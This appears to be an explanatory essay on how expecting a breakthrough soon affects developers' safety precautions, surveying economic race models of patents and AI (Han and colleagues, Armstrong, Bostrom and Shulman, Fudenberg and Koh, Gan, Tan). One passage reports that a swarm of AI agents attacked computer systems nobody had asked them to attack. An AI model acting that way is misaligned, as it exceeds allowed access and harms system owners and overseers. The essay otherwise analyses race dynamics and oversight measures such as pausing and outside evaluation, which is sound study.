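# How expecting a breakthrough soon changes the behaviour of those who develop risky technologies

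## What it means to expect a breakthrough soon, and how caution can be measured

People who build a dangerous technology usually have some idea of when it will work. This may be a timeline in the strict sense, meaning a spread of probabilities over dates, or just a feeling that the last obstacle will soon be overcome. Either can change how fast they work and how many precautions they take. A developer here means a person, laboratory, company or state that can choose how fast and how carefully to build. With the atomic bomb, experiments that make pathogens spread more easily, and now advanced artificial intelligence (AI), developers have had to decide what to do when success seemed close.

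There are two opposed views of what developers do when they expect a breakthrough soon. One is that they cut safety testing because a delay could let a competitor get there first. A month of testing hardly affects who wins if the breakthrough is twenty years off, but it may decide the winner if the breakthrough is three months off. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, got this result from a simulated population of competing developers. Developers who ignored safety took over when the breakthrough was only a few steps away, while those who took precautions persisted when it was many steps away. When the chance of disaster was very high, developers took precautions at either distance.

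The other answer is that developers become more cautious as a breakthrough nears, because the danger is nearer too. A remote hazard is easy to put off and hard to study, since there is nothing yet to test. Once the technology partly works, its developers can see it go wrong, and they stop and check. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reasoned this way when he called for slower AI development in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks, whereas people can learn more from current models.

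A single developer could feel both pulls. Which one wins may depend on what exactly the developer believes to be near.

### Three things that can be near

Suppose a laboratory is working on a vaccine that spreads by itself among wild bats. The vaccine could stop a bat virus before it reaches people, but the vaccine could also mutate after release, and nobody could recall it. The laboratory's director has a view on how soon anyone will get the vaccine to work (the nearness of the breakthrough), how close a competitor is to the same vaccine (the nearness of a rival), and how soon the bat virus will start to infect people (the nearness of the threat).

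The time left until a breakthrough, the presence of rivals and the public's need for the technology can change independently. Suppose a vaccine seems twelve months from working, no other laboratory is trying to make one, and the virus shows no sign of spreading to people. The director can add a year of cage trials and lose only time. If a foreign institute then announces an equally advanced candidate and the virus still shows no sign of spreading to people, the public needs the vaccine no sooner than before, but the director could now lose the contract and the credit. If the institute instead closes and a farm worker catches the virus, the director has no rival, but more people may die with each month of trials, and even a conscientious director might cut them short. If the farm worker falls ill while the vaccine is still ten years away, skipping a test this month achieves very little.

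The danger from the vaccine itself is separate from the danger from the virus. This danger begins with the breakthrough, or slightly earlier if an unfinished strain escapes. People who expect developers to become more careful as the breakthrough approaches are thinking of the danger from the vaccine.

All of this concerns beliefs. The director reacts to the institute's press release whether or not it is true. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that share a risk of disaster and learn of each other's decisions only after a delay. Each suspects that the other may be a type of firm that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both continue until the disaster happens, even when each would have stopped if the other had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that safe AI is possible and that his company, Anthropic, would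 stop if it came to think otherwise.

The belief can be wrong. The researcher Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast on AI is not clearly good even for the people doing it, and compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their hurry is evidence of what they think will benefit them. Explaining a developer's conduct therefore requires knowing what the developer expected at the time, preferably from letters or minutes. The date the technology arrived is a poor substitute.

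### Caution as something one can observe

The words "careful" and "reckless" are hard to use as evidence unless they refer to specific acts. The most obvious act is testing, and its simplest measure is the number of days between finishing a product and releasing it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a common worry that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. One could check this by comparing the planned and actual length of testing for the same product. The number of days alone can mislead, because better tools may do in a week what used to take a month.

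A second measure is the share of resources that goes to safety. In AI the main resource is compute, meaning chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three figures that would let the public follow what happens in AI companies, and one of them is how compute is allocated. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company regards compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

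That is more convincing for the number of chips than for what they are used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, sort the jobs and publish the totals, but they concede that nobody has a precise definition of work that makes AI more capable. They would count any job that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They also warn that a company's figures can gradually become too flattering without anybody lying, for instance when staff misclassify jobs or when work moves to computers outside the company.

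Willingness to pause seems to be the clearest sign of caution, but it is an imperfect one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines the frontier as the most advanced level that any developer has reached. Racing means developing at full speed, pausing means developing at zero speed, and pacing means holding the frontier to a speed that safety work can match. A pause does not remove risks that already exist. For example, it would not remove vaccinated bats that are already in the wild. If the frontier has run ahead of safety, danger in the paper's model continues to arise until safety catches up. A developer may also refuse to pause and still want to slow down, which is Amodei's position.

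Secrecy can be careful or troubling, depending on what the developer hides. A laboratory that withholds the recipe for a dangerous virus is being careful. Hidden progress is troubling because, as Fudenberg and Koh show, a firm that can conceal its advances for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to keep up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will make developers more secretive and so make a proper public debate about the risks harder.

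The measure closest to the ordinary meaning of recklessness is the risk a developer knowingly accepts. A developer who goes ahead believing the chance of disaster is 10% is reckless in a way that one who sincerely but wrongly believes it is 0.1% is not, although the physical danger may be the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. People rarely write down such estimates, and anyone who expects others to read theirs has a reason to give a low one.

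These measures can give different results for the same developer. Suppose a company's compute doubles from 100 units to 200, and it raises safety work from 5 units to 20 and capability research from 50 to 100. Its safety budget has quadrupled, and the safety share has risen from 5% to 10%. The company is more cautious by share but not by speed, because it is moving faster than before.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety and leaves capability research alone, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In a scenario that starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51%. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), finds that requiring three racing companies to each put a quarter of their compute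 into safety lowers the chance from 75% to 53.6%, while a slower common pace, chosen for their joint benefit, lowers it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption of the scenario, not a forecast. Still, if the model is even roughly right, a study that looked only at safety budgets would miss the much larger effect of speed.

### The basic ideas about races and risk

A safety-speed trade-off exists when precautions use up time or money that could have gone into progress. Han and colleagues model it by having careless developers work at, say, 1.5 times the speed of careful ones, so a job that takes a careful developer twelve rounds takes a careless one eight. The trade-off doesn't always hold, because a test that catches a flaw early can save months of rework.

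A race is a contest in which being first brings a much larger reward than being second. The two laboratories developing bat vaccine are in a race if the health ministry will sign only one contract, but there is hardly a race if it will buy from both, because the laboratory that finishes second then loses little.

Pre-emption means acting earlier than one would alone, because a rival might act first. Without a rival, the director would run trials for 24 months. She thinks the institute could release its vaccine in month 18, so she plans for month 17. The institute hears of this and plans for month 16. Neither has learned anything new about whether the vaccine is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes AI developers' readiness to bypass safeguards to an acute fear that a rival will act first.

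The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Gan gives the example of 1% a month. Over a year, the probability of disaster is then about 11%, slightly less than 12% because each month's 1% applies only if the earlier months passed without disaster. A rate of 2% a month for six months also gives about 11%, so halving the monthly rate doesn't make development safer if it then takes twice as long. Each month of using a risky technology adds some danger, and so does each step up to a more powerful version, whose properties nobody knows yet. Going slower adds months of use before development is finished, so it reduces the total danger only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime.

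An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Take two laboratories that compete for a prize worth 100, where each either completes its tests or skips them. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one skips, that one wins. Any skipping brings a chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The average winnings are then:

| | Disaster chance 30% | Disaster chance 60% |
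|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 each | 50 each |
| One skips | 70 for the skipper, 0 for the tester | 40 for the skipper, 0 for the tester |
| Both skip | 35 each | 20 each |

With a 30% chance of disaster, each laboratory does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with 35, when they would have had 50 if both had tested. With a 60% chance, each does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. Testing yields 50 rather than 40 if the rival tests, and skipping yields 20 rather than 0 if the rival skips. There are therefore two equilibria, a safe one in which both test and a dangerous one in which both skip, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

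### Why the forecast may not be the cause

A developer that starts cutting its tests after coming to expect a breakthrough soon may be doing so for other reasons. A technology that is close to working also attracts investors and competitors, and its makers know more about how it fails than they did five years earlier. Each of these could change the developer's conduct even if the forecast had no effect, a problem statisticians call confounding.

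Funding and competition could each affect both how soon a breakthrough comes and how risky its development is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as people at all kinds of tasks). In its model, more resources per firm always bring the breakthrough sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses once the number of firms passes a critical point. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model in which each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter.

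Amodei justified his September call by saying that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The call coincided with a shorter forecast, an alarming incident and a commercial position that a slowdown might suit, so we cannot tell from the call alone how much each contributed.

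The causation can also run in the other direction. A company that has already decided to move fast may announce that success is near because saying so helps it raise money.

Subtracting everything that arrives with a forecast would be a mistake, though, because the forecast may have caused some of it. If a published forecast leads investors to fund three new rivals, those rivals are part of the forecast's effect. But if a laboratory discovery led to both the forecast and the rivals, the rivals would have appeared without the forecast. Someone deciding whether to publish a timeline needs to know which case is more common.

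Formal models separate causes perfectly, because the modeller can change the distance to the prize without changing its size, but the results depend on assumptions about how developers choose. Experiments can assign people at random to a near or a distant finish, or to a strong or a weak rival. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. From then on, the expected number of remaining rounds stayed the same however long the game had lasted, so the experiment is better suited to studying the effect of a rival's position than the effect of a near finish. Players in such games risk only their winnings, a much smaller loss than the destruction of a city.

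Field data on patents and scientific priority cover many cases with real careers and money at stake, but researchers usually have to guess what the competitors believed, and the teams closest to finishing may also be the richest or most able. Archives can contain better evidence of belief. Sometimes they also show a developer's own success getting closer while a rival's seems less likely, as when fear of a German atomic bomb faded while the American one was nearing completion, though that is a single wartime project. AI company leaders often give dated forecasts, but to audiences they want to persuade. How their companies use testing time and compute is harder to fake, although outsiders still see mainly what the companies choose to publish.

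## Race models: why a near prize speeds developers up

Economists have built formal models of races since the late 1970s, mostly of races for patents. Patents suit such models because the first firm to make an invention gets the exclusive right to it, while a firm that makes it a week later may get nothing. Firms in these models speed up by spending more on research, and there is no risk of accidents. The models can therefore show whether firms hurry when success is near, but not whether they drop precautions to do so. Later models of AI races include precautions.

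### Races in which nobody gets closer

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and a reformulation under the same title (Lee and Wilde, 1980), each firm chooses how much to spend on research. That spending sets the firm's hazard rate, which here means its chance of making the discovery at any given moment, and past work has no effect on it.

Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance of success each month. It expects to wait 20 months at the start, and after three years of failure it still expects to wait another 20 months. Statisticians call such a process memoryless. The laboratory can believe that a breakthrough is near, in the sense that the monthly chance is high, but no amount of work brings it nearer, and no laboratory can be ahead of another. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected that this is hardly a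 race.

### Races with steps

In the simplest of their own models, a firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has already spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed rate, and the patent would repay one firm's costs but not both firms'. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other stays out. The later firm would have almost as good a chance of winning, but it could never catch up in time spent on research. Both firms can foresee a moment when the leader would expect a profit even with competition and the follower would still expect a loss. The follower would have to quit then, so it does better not to start.

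A firm that has fallen behind stays in the race only if it has some hope of taking the lead, through a lucky early result or by working unobserved. Fudenberg and colleagues also modelled this kind of secrecy. In their model, a firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it learns its rival's choice only after the period ends.

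Suppose the patent is worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step for 4 or sprint two steps for 12. If two firms are level with two steps to go, both sprint. Each pays 12 for an even chance of 100, so each expects to gain 38. With eight steps to go, both still sprint, for four periods, and each expects to gain only 2. Each would expect to gain 18 if both took single steps, but a firm that does this against a sprinter falls behind and can expect nothing. With nine steps to go, sprinting all the way would cost each firm more than it could expect to win, so both choose at random between resting, taking one step and taking two.

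In this model, a near prize speeds firms up because a head-to-head sprint is profitable only near the finish. A bigger prize has a similar effect. If the patent is worth 200, a sprint becomes certain 16 steps from the finish instead of eight.

A leader also has to sprint more often when the prize is near, to discourage the firm behind it. A firm that is one step behind either quits or sprints to draw level, and drawing level is worth more when little work remains afterwards. With the patent worth 100, a leader sprints 14% of the time with seven steps to go and 68% of the time with three. A firm two steps behind quits, and the leader then drops back to the cheaper pace.

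The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied similar races in the same years. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that includes their joint work, found that a firm far enough ahead behaves as though it had no rival. The lead required depends on the distance to the finish and on how much each firm values the patent, how patient it is and how good it is at research. In a race with several stages and an element of chance, Vickers found that firms worked hardest when they were close together and had few stages left. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, showed that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

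A leader has two reasons to outspend a follower, one of which would apply even to a developer with no rivals. Suppose a finished invention is worth 100 to a firm, a half-finished one 60 and one not yet begun 31. The earlier stages are worth less because more cost and delay remain. Reaching the halfway point gains the firm 29 and finishing gains it another 40, so it has more reason to work hard in the second half. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski calls this the pure progress effect and credits it to a 1987 model by Grossman and Shapiro.

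The other reason is that a leader's next step may make the follower give up, while a follower's next step only brings the two level again, with both spending heavily. For the same reason, rivals try hardest when they are level. In the example with a patent worth 100, two firms that are level with two steps to go each expect to gain 38. If one were a step ahead, it would expect to gain 88 and the other would expect to gain nothing.

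People in laboratory races only partly behave as these models predict. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort and followers the least. But in *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment that took its title from Harris and Vickers's paper, leaders did not outspend followers who were only a little behind.

If taking precautions sets a developer back some steps, the worst time to ask for them would be when two developers are level and almost finished. A developer with a safe lead could take them without risking the race, however far it is from the finish, although these models cannot show whether it would.

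### When knowledge lets a developer ease off

Firms that fall behind often don't give up. When the chip maker Transmeta unveiled a processor in 2000 that used very little power, Intel promised to match it by the middle of 2001. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) presents a model that allows for this, and the result casts doubt on the idea that effort must rise as success approaches.

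Doraszelski dropped the separate stages and made a firm's chance of discovery at any moment depend on its current work plus its stock of knowledge from past work. For example, bacterial cultures that a laboratory started last month may produce the discovery this month even if it starts no new ones. A firm with a large stock of knowledge can spend less and still have a good chance of winning, which Doraszelski calls the pure knowledge effect.

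Whether this effect dominates depends on how much each further unit of knowledge adds to the chance of discovery. Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. In half of them, each unit adds the same amount, so a firm spends less as its knowledge grows, and the follower outspends the leader. In the other half, each unit adds more than the one before. Spending then usually rises at first, but in roughly two-thirds of those cases further knowledge makes the firm spend less by the time its stock of knowledge levels off.

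In one simulated race, the leader starts with one and a half times the level of knowledge that such firms eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder throughout. It wins only 14% of the races that end almost at once, but about 28% of all races. The leader accepts this because it remains the clear favourite and saves money. Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, similarly found that leaders ease off if firms learn from their research, but that without such learning leaders work harder as their lead grows.

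These results depend on the assumption that past knowledge can produce a discovery without current work. Doraszelski concedes that if knowledge helps only in combination with current work, leaders have more reason to keep spending. This second assumption seems to fit large engineering projects better, since a bomb programme with excellent designs still has to produce the uranium.

If the losing firm can copy the invention immediately and for free, each firm would like the other to do the research, and both spend too little on it. A near breakthrough may then lead them to wait rather than speed up.

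### Adding precautions to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first true AI, in which each team chooses its own safety level, between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of building a successful AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is low.

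A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's own enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times its enmity, *e*. But it also adds the same amount of risk, equal to the reduction, to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if this is 1 or more, all teams take full precautions.

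If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams stay careful and weak ones skimp on safety. The danger arises when every team happens to be weak, because the winner will then be one that skimped.

If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. At any higher level, the second team could overtake it while still taking some precautions, and a team with an enmity of 1 prefers even a small chance of its own success to a rival's success.

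For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely in every column when no team knows any team's capabilities. When µ is 2, making capabilities public is the most dangerous arrangement. It is safer than private knowledge in the last column, where skimping on safety matters more than capability and the teams are only moderately hostile. Adding competitors can outweigh these differences. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is 60% even when no capabilities are known.

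The teams in this model choose once, and none of its quantities represents the number of years until AI works. If the forecast for AI's arrival fell from twenty years to two, every figure in the table would stay the same, unless the new forecast also changed what the teams knew or how they felt about each other.

A near prize might make developers less careful indirectly. Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the ignorant case, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. As a technology gets nearer, its developers presumably find out who is good at building it, and the danger rises. But they become less careful because they learn about capabilities, since no team can work out where it stands from a date alone.

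### The number of steps as a timeline

Han and colleagues do include something like a calendar, the number of steps, *W*, from the start of the race to the breakthrough. Careful developers complete one step per round and careless ones complete *s* steps, where *s* is again 1.5. The first to finish gets a prize, *B*, of 10,000, and developers who finish together split it. In every round, developers also divide a benefit, *b*, of 4 from the products they sell. Precautions cost 1 per round. Careless developers may get caught and lose that round's sales, or suffer a disaster and lose everything they have won. The chance of disaster applies to the race as a whole, so being careless for longer does not increase it.

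The timeline matters through the prize per step, *B*/*W*. If *W* is 100, this is 100, or 25 times the sales that developers divide in a round. If *W* is 1,000,000, it is 0.01, and the sales are 400 times as large. The table gives average winnings per round for two developers when carelessness carries a 60% risk of disaster and a 10% chance per round of getting caught:

| | *W* = 100 | *W* = 1,000,000 |
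|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 51 each | 1.01 each |
| One careless | 61 for the careless one, 0.84 for the careful one | 0.87 for the careless one, 0.84 for the careful one |
| Both careless | 31 each | 0.80 each |

The risk is 60% in both races, but each developer does better by being careless in the short race and by taking precautions in the long one, whatever the rival does. In the short race, both developers therefore end up with 31 when they could have had 51.

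In the short race, two developers are better off both being careful than both being careless if the risk of disaster, *p*, is above a threshold. Sales are tiny next to the prize, *B*, so this calculation leaves them out. If both developers are careful, each wins half the prize on average over *W* rounds, which is *B*/(2*W*) per round. If both are careless, they finish sooner and average *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Being careful is therefore better for both when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 if *s* is 1.5.

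Precautions may still fail to spread, because the simulated developers copy one another and are more likely to copy someone who has earned more. Suppose half of them are careful and half careless. A careful developer averages *B*/2*W* against careful rivals and loses the prize to careless ones, so it averages *B*/4*W* overall. A careless developer that avoids disaster averages *sB*/*W* against careful rivals and *sB*/2*W* against careless ones, or 3*sB*/4*W* overall. Careful developers earn more on average only when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), which requires the risk of disaster, *p*, to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78.

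When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, all developers would earn more if everyone were careful, but the careless ones beat the careful ones they meet, and others copy them. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Below 0.33, developers earn more if all of them are careless. Above 0.78, carelessness dies out even with the prize only 100 steps away, so a near prize does not make developers careless if they think carelessness will probably ruin them. At a risk of 0.9, a careless developer facing a careful one averages 15 per round, when it could have had 51 by being careful too.

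Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. With five teams, its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless team, which then wins.

Retaliation doesn't help much in the short race. Some of the simulated developers begin carefully and then copy their rival's previous move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but in the short race a single careful round against a careless rival is enough to lose the prize. Detection is also a weak deterrent, because a developer who is caught loses a share of 4, while the prize is worth 100 or more per round. In the long race, both retaliation and detection restrain careless developers. At some middling risks, they even sustain precautions when developers would earn more on average without them, though these earnings leave out the effects on everyone who is not a developer.

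### How far the assumptions carry the result

The prize is fixed, and it affects winnings almost entirely through *B*/*W*, its size divided by its distance. A developer that comes to believe AI is worth ten times as much will therefore act much like one that believes it is ten times nearer. In practice the same news may change both beliefs, for example when a model does something years earlier than anyone expected. Han and colleagues don't model accidents that delay the breakthrough for everyone. They suggest that talk about how close AGI is could change the race.

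Counting winnings per round also affects the result, because it makes an early finish valuable to the developers as a group. Counting them per race instead, and again ignoring the sales, removes the group's gain from speed. Carelessness is then never good for developers as a whole, but a dilemma zone remains, from 0 to 0.67.

A more serious limitation for studying what happens when forecasts shorten is that *W* is the length of the whole race. Each developer keeps one strategy from the first step to the last, and even those who retaliate respond only to their rival's conduct. The model therefore compares developers in short races with developers in long ones, rather than following one developer through a long race as the end approaches. Treating the last hundred steps of a long race as a new short race would mean assuming that the developers start it level and are free to choose again. People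 do seem to respond to their position, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests.

In Han and colleagues' model, the disaster falls mainly on the developer that took the risk. When they had careful rivals lose their winnings too, the thresholds for the short race did not change, because a careful developer facing a careless one was going to lose the prize anyway, so the disaster made little difference to it. This test covers only the other competitors' winnings, and a disaster that strikes everyone can give developers other reasons to stop.

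Imitation is the model's least realistic assumption. The simulation has 100 developers, who can see what others earn and copy them. Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, and they cannot observe many races before choosing how to run their own. For much of the dilemma zone the assumption makes no difference, because a developer that simply calculated its own interest would also be careless. With *s* at 1.5, that holds for risks up to 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. At higher risks, such as 70%, a developer that expects its rival to take precautions does best to take them too, even if the prize is very near. At these risks, carelessness spreads in the simulation only because it does better on average against a mixed population.

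## Models with a shared disaster: when developers stop

In Han and colleagues' race, careless developers mainly ruin themselves. An escaped pathogen or an uncontrollable AI could ruin every developer, including those that took precautions or lost the race. This shared danger might lead developers to stop, but it might also lead them to hurry, since a developer that holds back alone is no safer. Researchers have derived both results since 2025, and which one they get depends mostly on what they assume a developer expects its rival to do.

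### Stopping where the rival can see it

A disaster hurts every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model too, but those teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms react. Each firm develops the technology at the same speed until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate depends only on the frontier. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep their profits. If only one stops, the danger continues because the other is still moving the frontier.

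If another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3%, the firm does better to continue when the work carries a 2% chance of ending those profits for good, and to stop when the chance is 4%. This rule gives two bounds on how far the frontier will go. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist would stop. The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop for good. This firm goes further than the monopolist because it can still win customers from a rival. With one of the paper's sets of numbers, and time counted in years, the lower bound is 1.9 years of development and the upper bound is 3.5.

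If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the upper bound. Beyond that bound, each would rather stop than continue alone, and both know this, so whichever stops first can count on the other to follow immediately.

This is harder to count on if the news travels slowly. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing. If both firms stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits. If both race until the disaster, each gets 1.2. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.7. Stopping first therefore risks a small loss for a large gain, but the gain comes only when the rival finds out and stops too. If finding out takes more than 15 years on average, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until the disaster. The limit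 falls to 7 years if the technology is less dangerous, with a hazard rate of 0.6.

Even when news travels fast enough, each firm would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop makes some extra progress before it hears that the first has stopped. Both may therefore continue a little past the upper bound. Fudenberg and Koh prove that as the delay in news shrinks, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

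A lack of trust does more harm. Suppose news takes two years on average in the example with a hazard rate of 1. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival can be persuaded to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which firms that are willing to stop do so immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Above 17%, endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop will race forever at most 4% of the time.

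These percentages are low because the danger is great. With a hazard rate of 0.6, disaster is the only outcome under the same formulas when the chance is below 38%. Firms therefore need more trust to stop a moderately dangerous race than an extremely dangerous one.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make it harder for firms to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, both can stop at once. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first will soon find out whether its rival has stopped too.

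All this assumes that the danger ends when development does. If a finished technology remains dangerous, a firm still faces the risk after it stops, and the growth of the risk, rather than its current level, should make the firm stop. With a discount rate of 5% a year, a step that raises the annual hazard from 5% to 6% costs a firm about 10% of its expected future profits. A step from 20% to 21% costs it only about 4%, because it already expected less future profit. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It would make developers who already think they are in great danger less careful about adding to it.

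### A safety threshold that moves

Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down, pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh add a safety threshold, the level of technology that current safety research can handle, which rises at a constant speed whatever the firms do. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only when the technology frontier is above the threshold.

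In the simplest case, the hazard rate is *h* however far the frontier is above the threshold. Full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate *a* and lowers its rival's at a rate *b*, so when two firms are level and both develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow at *a* − *b*. The threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full development speed, and firms discount the future at a rate *r*.

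Suppose two level firms are on the threshold, each earning 1 a year. If they pace themselves to stay on it, their profits grow safely at *g*(*a* − *b*), which is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) to each. If they race, their profits grow at *a* − *b* but might end at any time, which is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*). The hazard rate *h* acts like an addition to the discount rate *r*, because later profits are less likely to arrive. Pacing and racing are worth the same when *h* = (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). This condition doesn't include *r*, so patience doesn't affect which is worth more in this simplest case, although it favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold.

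With *r* at 0.15 and *a* − *b* at 0.1, pacing is worth 10 if safety research moves at half the speed of development. Racing is worth the same if the hazard rate is 0.05, or roughly 5% a year. If safety research moves at only a fifth of the speed of development, pacing is worth 7.7, and the hazard rate has to reach 0.08 before racing is worth that little.

This compares two payoffs and is not the full equilibrium condition. Pacing can be an equilibrium once the hazard rate reaches these levels, but racing also remains one until the rate exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*. The table takes *a* as 0.2 and *b* as 0.1:

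| | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joint pacing to each firm | 10 | 7.7 |
| Hazard rate at which joint racing is worth the same | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hazard rate up to which racing remains an equilibrium | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Firms keep racing for so long because a leader that slows down alone loses some growth from its own progress and still suffers the damage from its rival's. If both firms slowed down, each would lose some growth but avoid some damage from the other's progress. In one of the paper's examples, a leader keeps racing because slowing down for a while, against a rival that never does, would leave it with only 1.5% less.

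Whether firms pause also depends on how far ahead of safety the frontier already is. During a pause, profits stop growing and the danger continues until safety catches up. With *g* at 0.5 and a hazard rate of 0.08, the paper's formulas imply that two level firms are willing to pause for up to about 2.3 years. If safety would need longer than that to catch up, both firms keep racing permanently. Firms that would have paced themselves from the start may therefore refuse to pause once they are too far ahead of safety, even though their preferences haven't changed.

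Two firms can enforce an agreement to pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Secrecy about unreleased technology weakens the threat. With *g* at 0.5, the agreement survives up to 8 years of secrecy if the hazard rate is 0.08, and up to 2 years if it is 0.06. At 0.051, where pacing is only just better than racing, ten weeks of secrecy are enough to break it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator watch their unreleased work, and mention METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

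In this version, an unreleased model poses no danger, which is doubtful for AI systems that a company already uses internally. But the firms in it also care only about their profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they minded the harm to everybody else.

### When the shared loss cancels out

David Tan reaches a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two developers can each deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes most or all of its value. If the deployed system turns out to be unsafe, both developers suffer the same loss.

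Suppose that deployment costs 9, the technology has a 90% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each developer 1,000, and only the first developer to deploy gets the technology's value, *V*. A developer that deploys first can expect 0.9*V* − 100 − 9, while one that lets its rival deploy can expect −100. Both figures include the expected loss of 100 from a disaster, so deploying first is better whenever *V* is above 10. If a disaster would cost 10,000, the expected loss rises to 1,000 in both cases and the threshold stays at 10.

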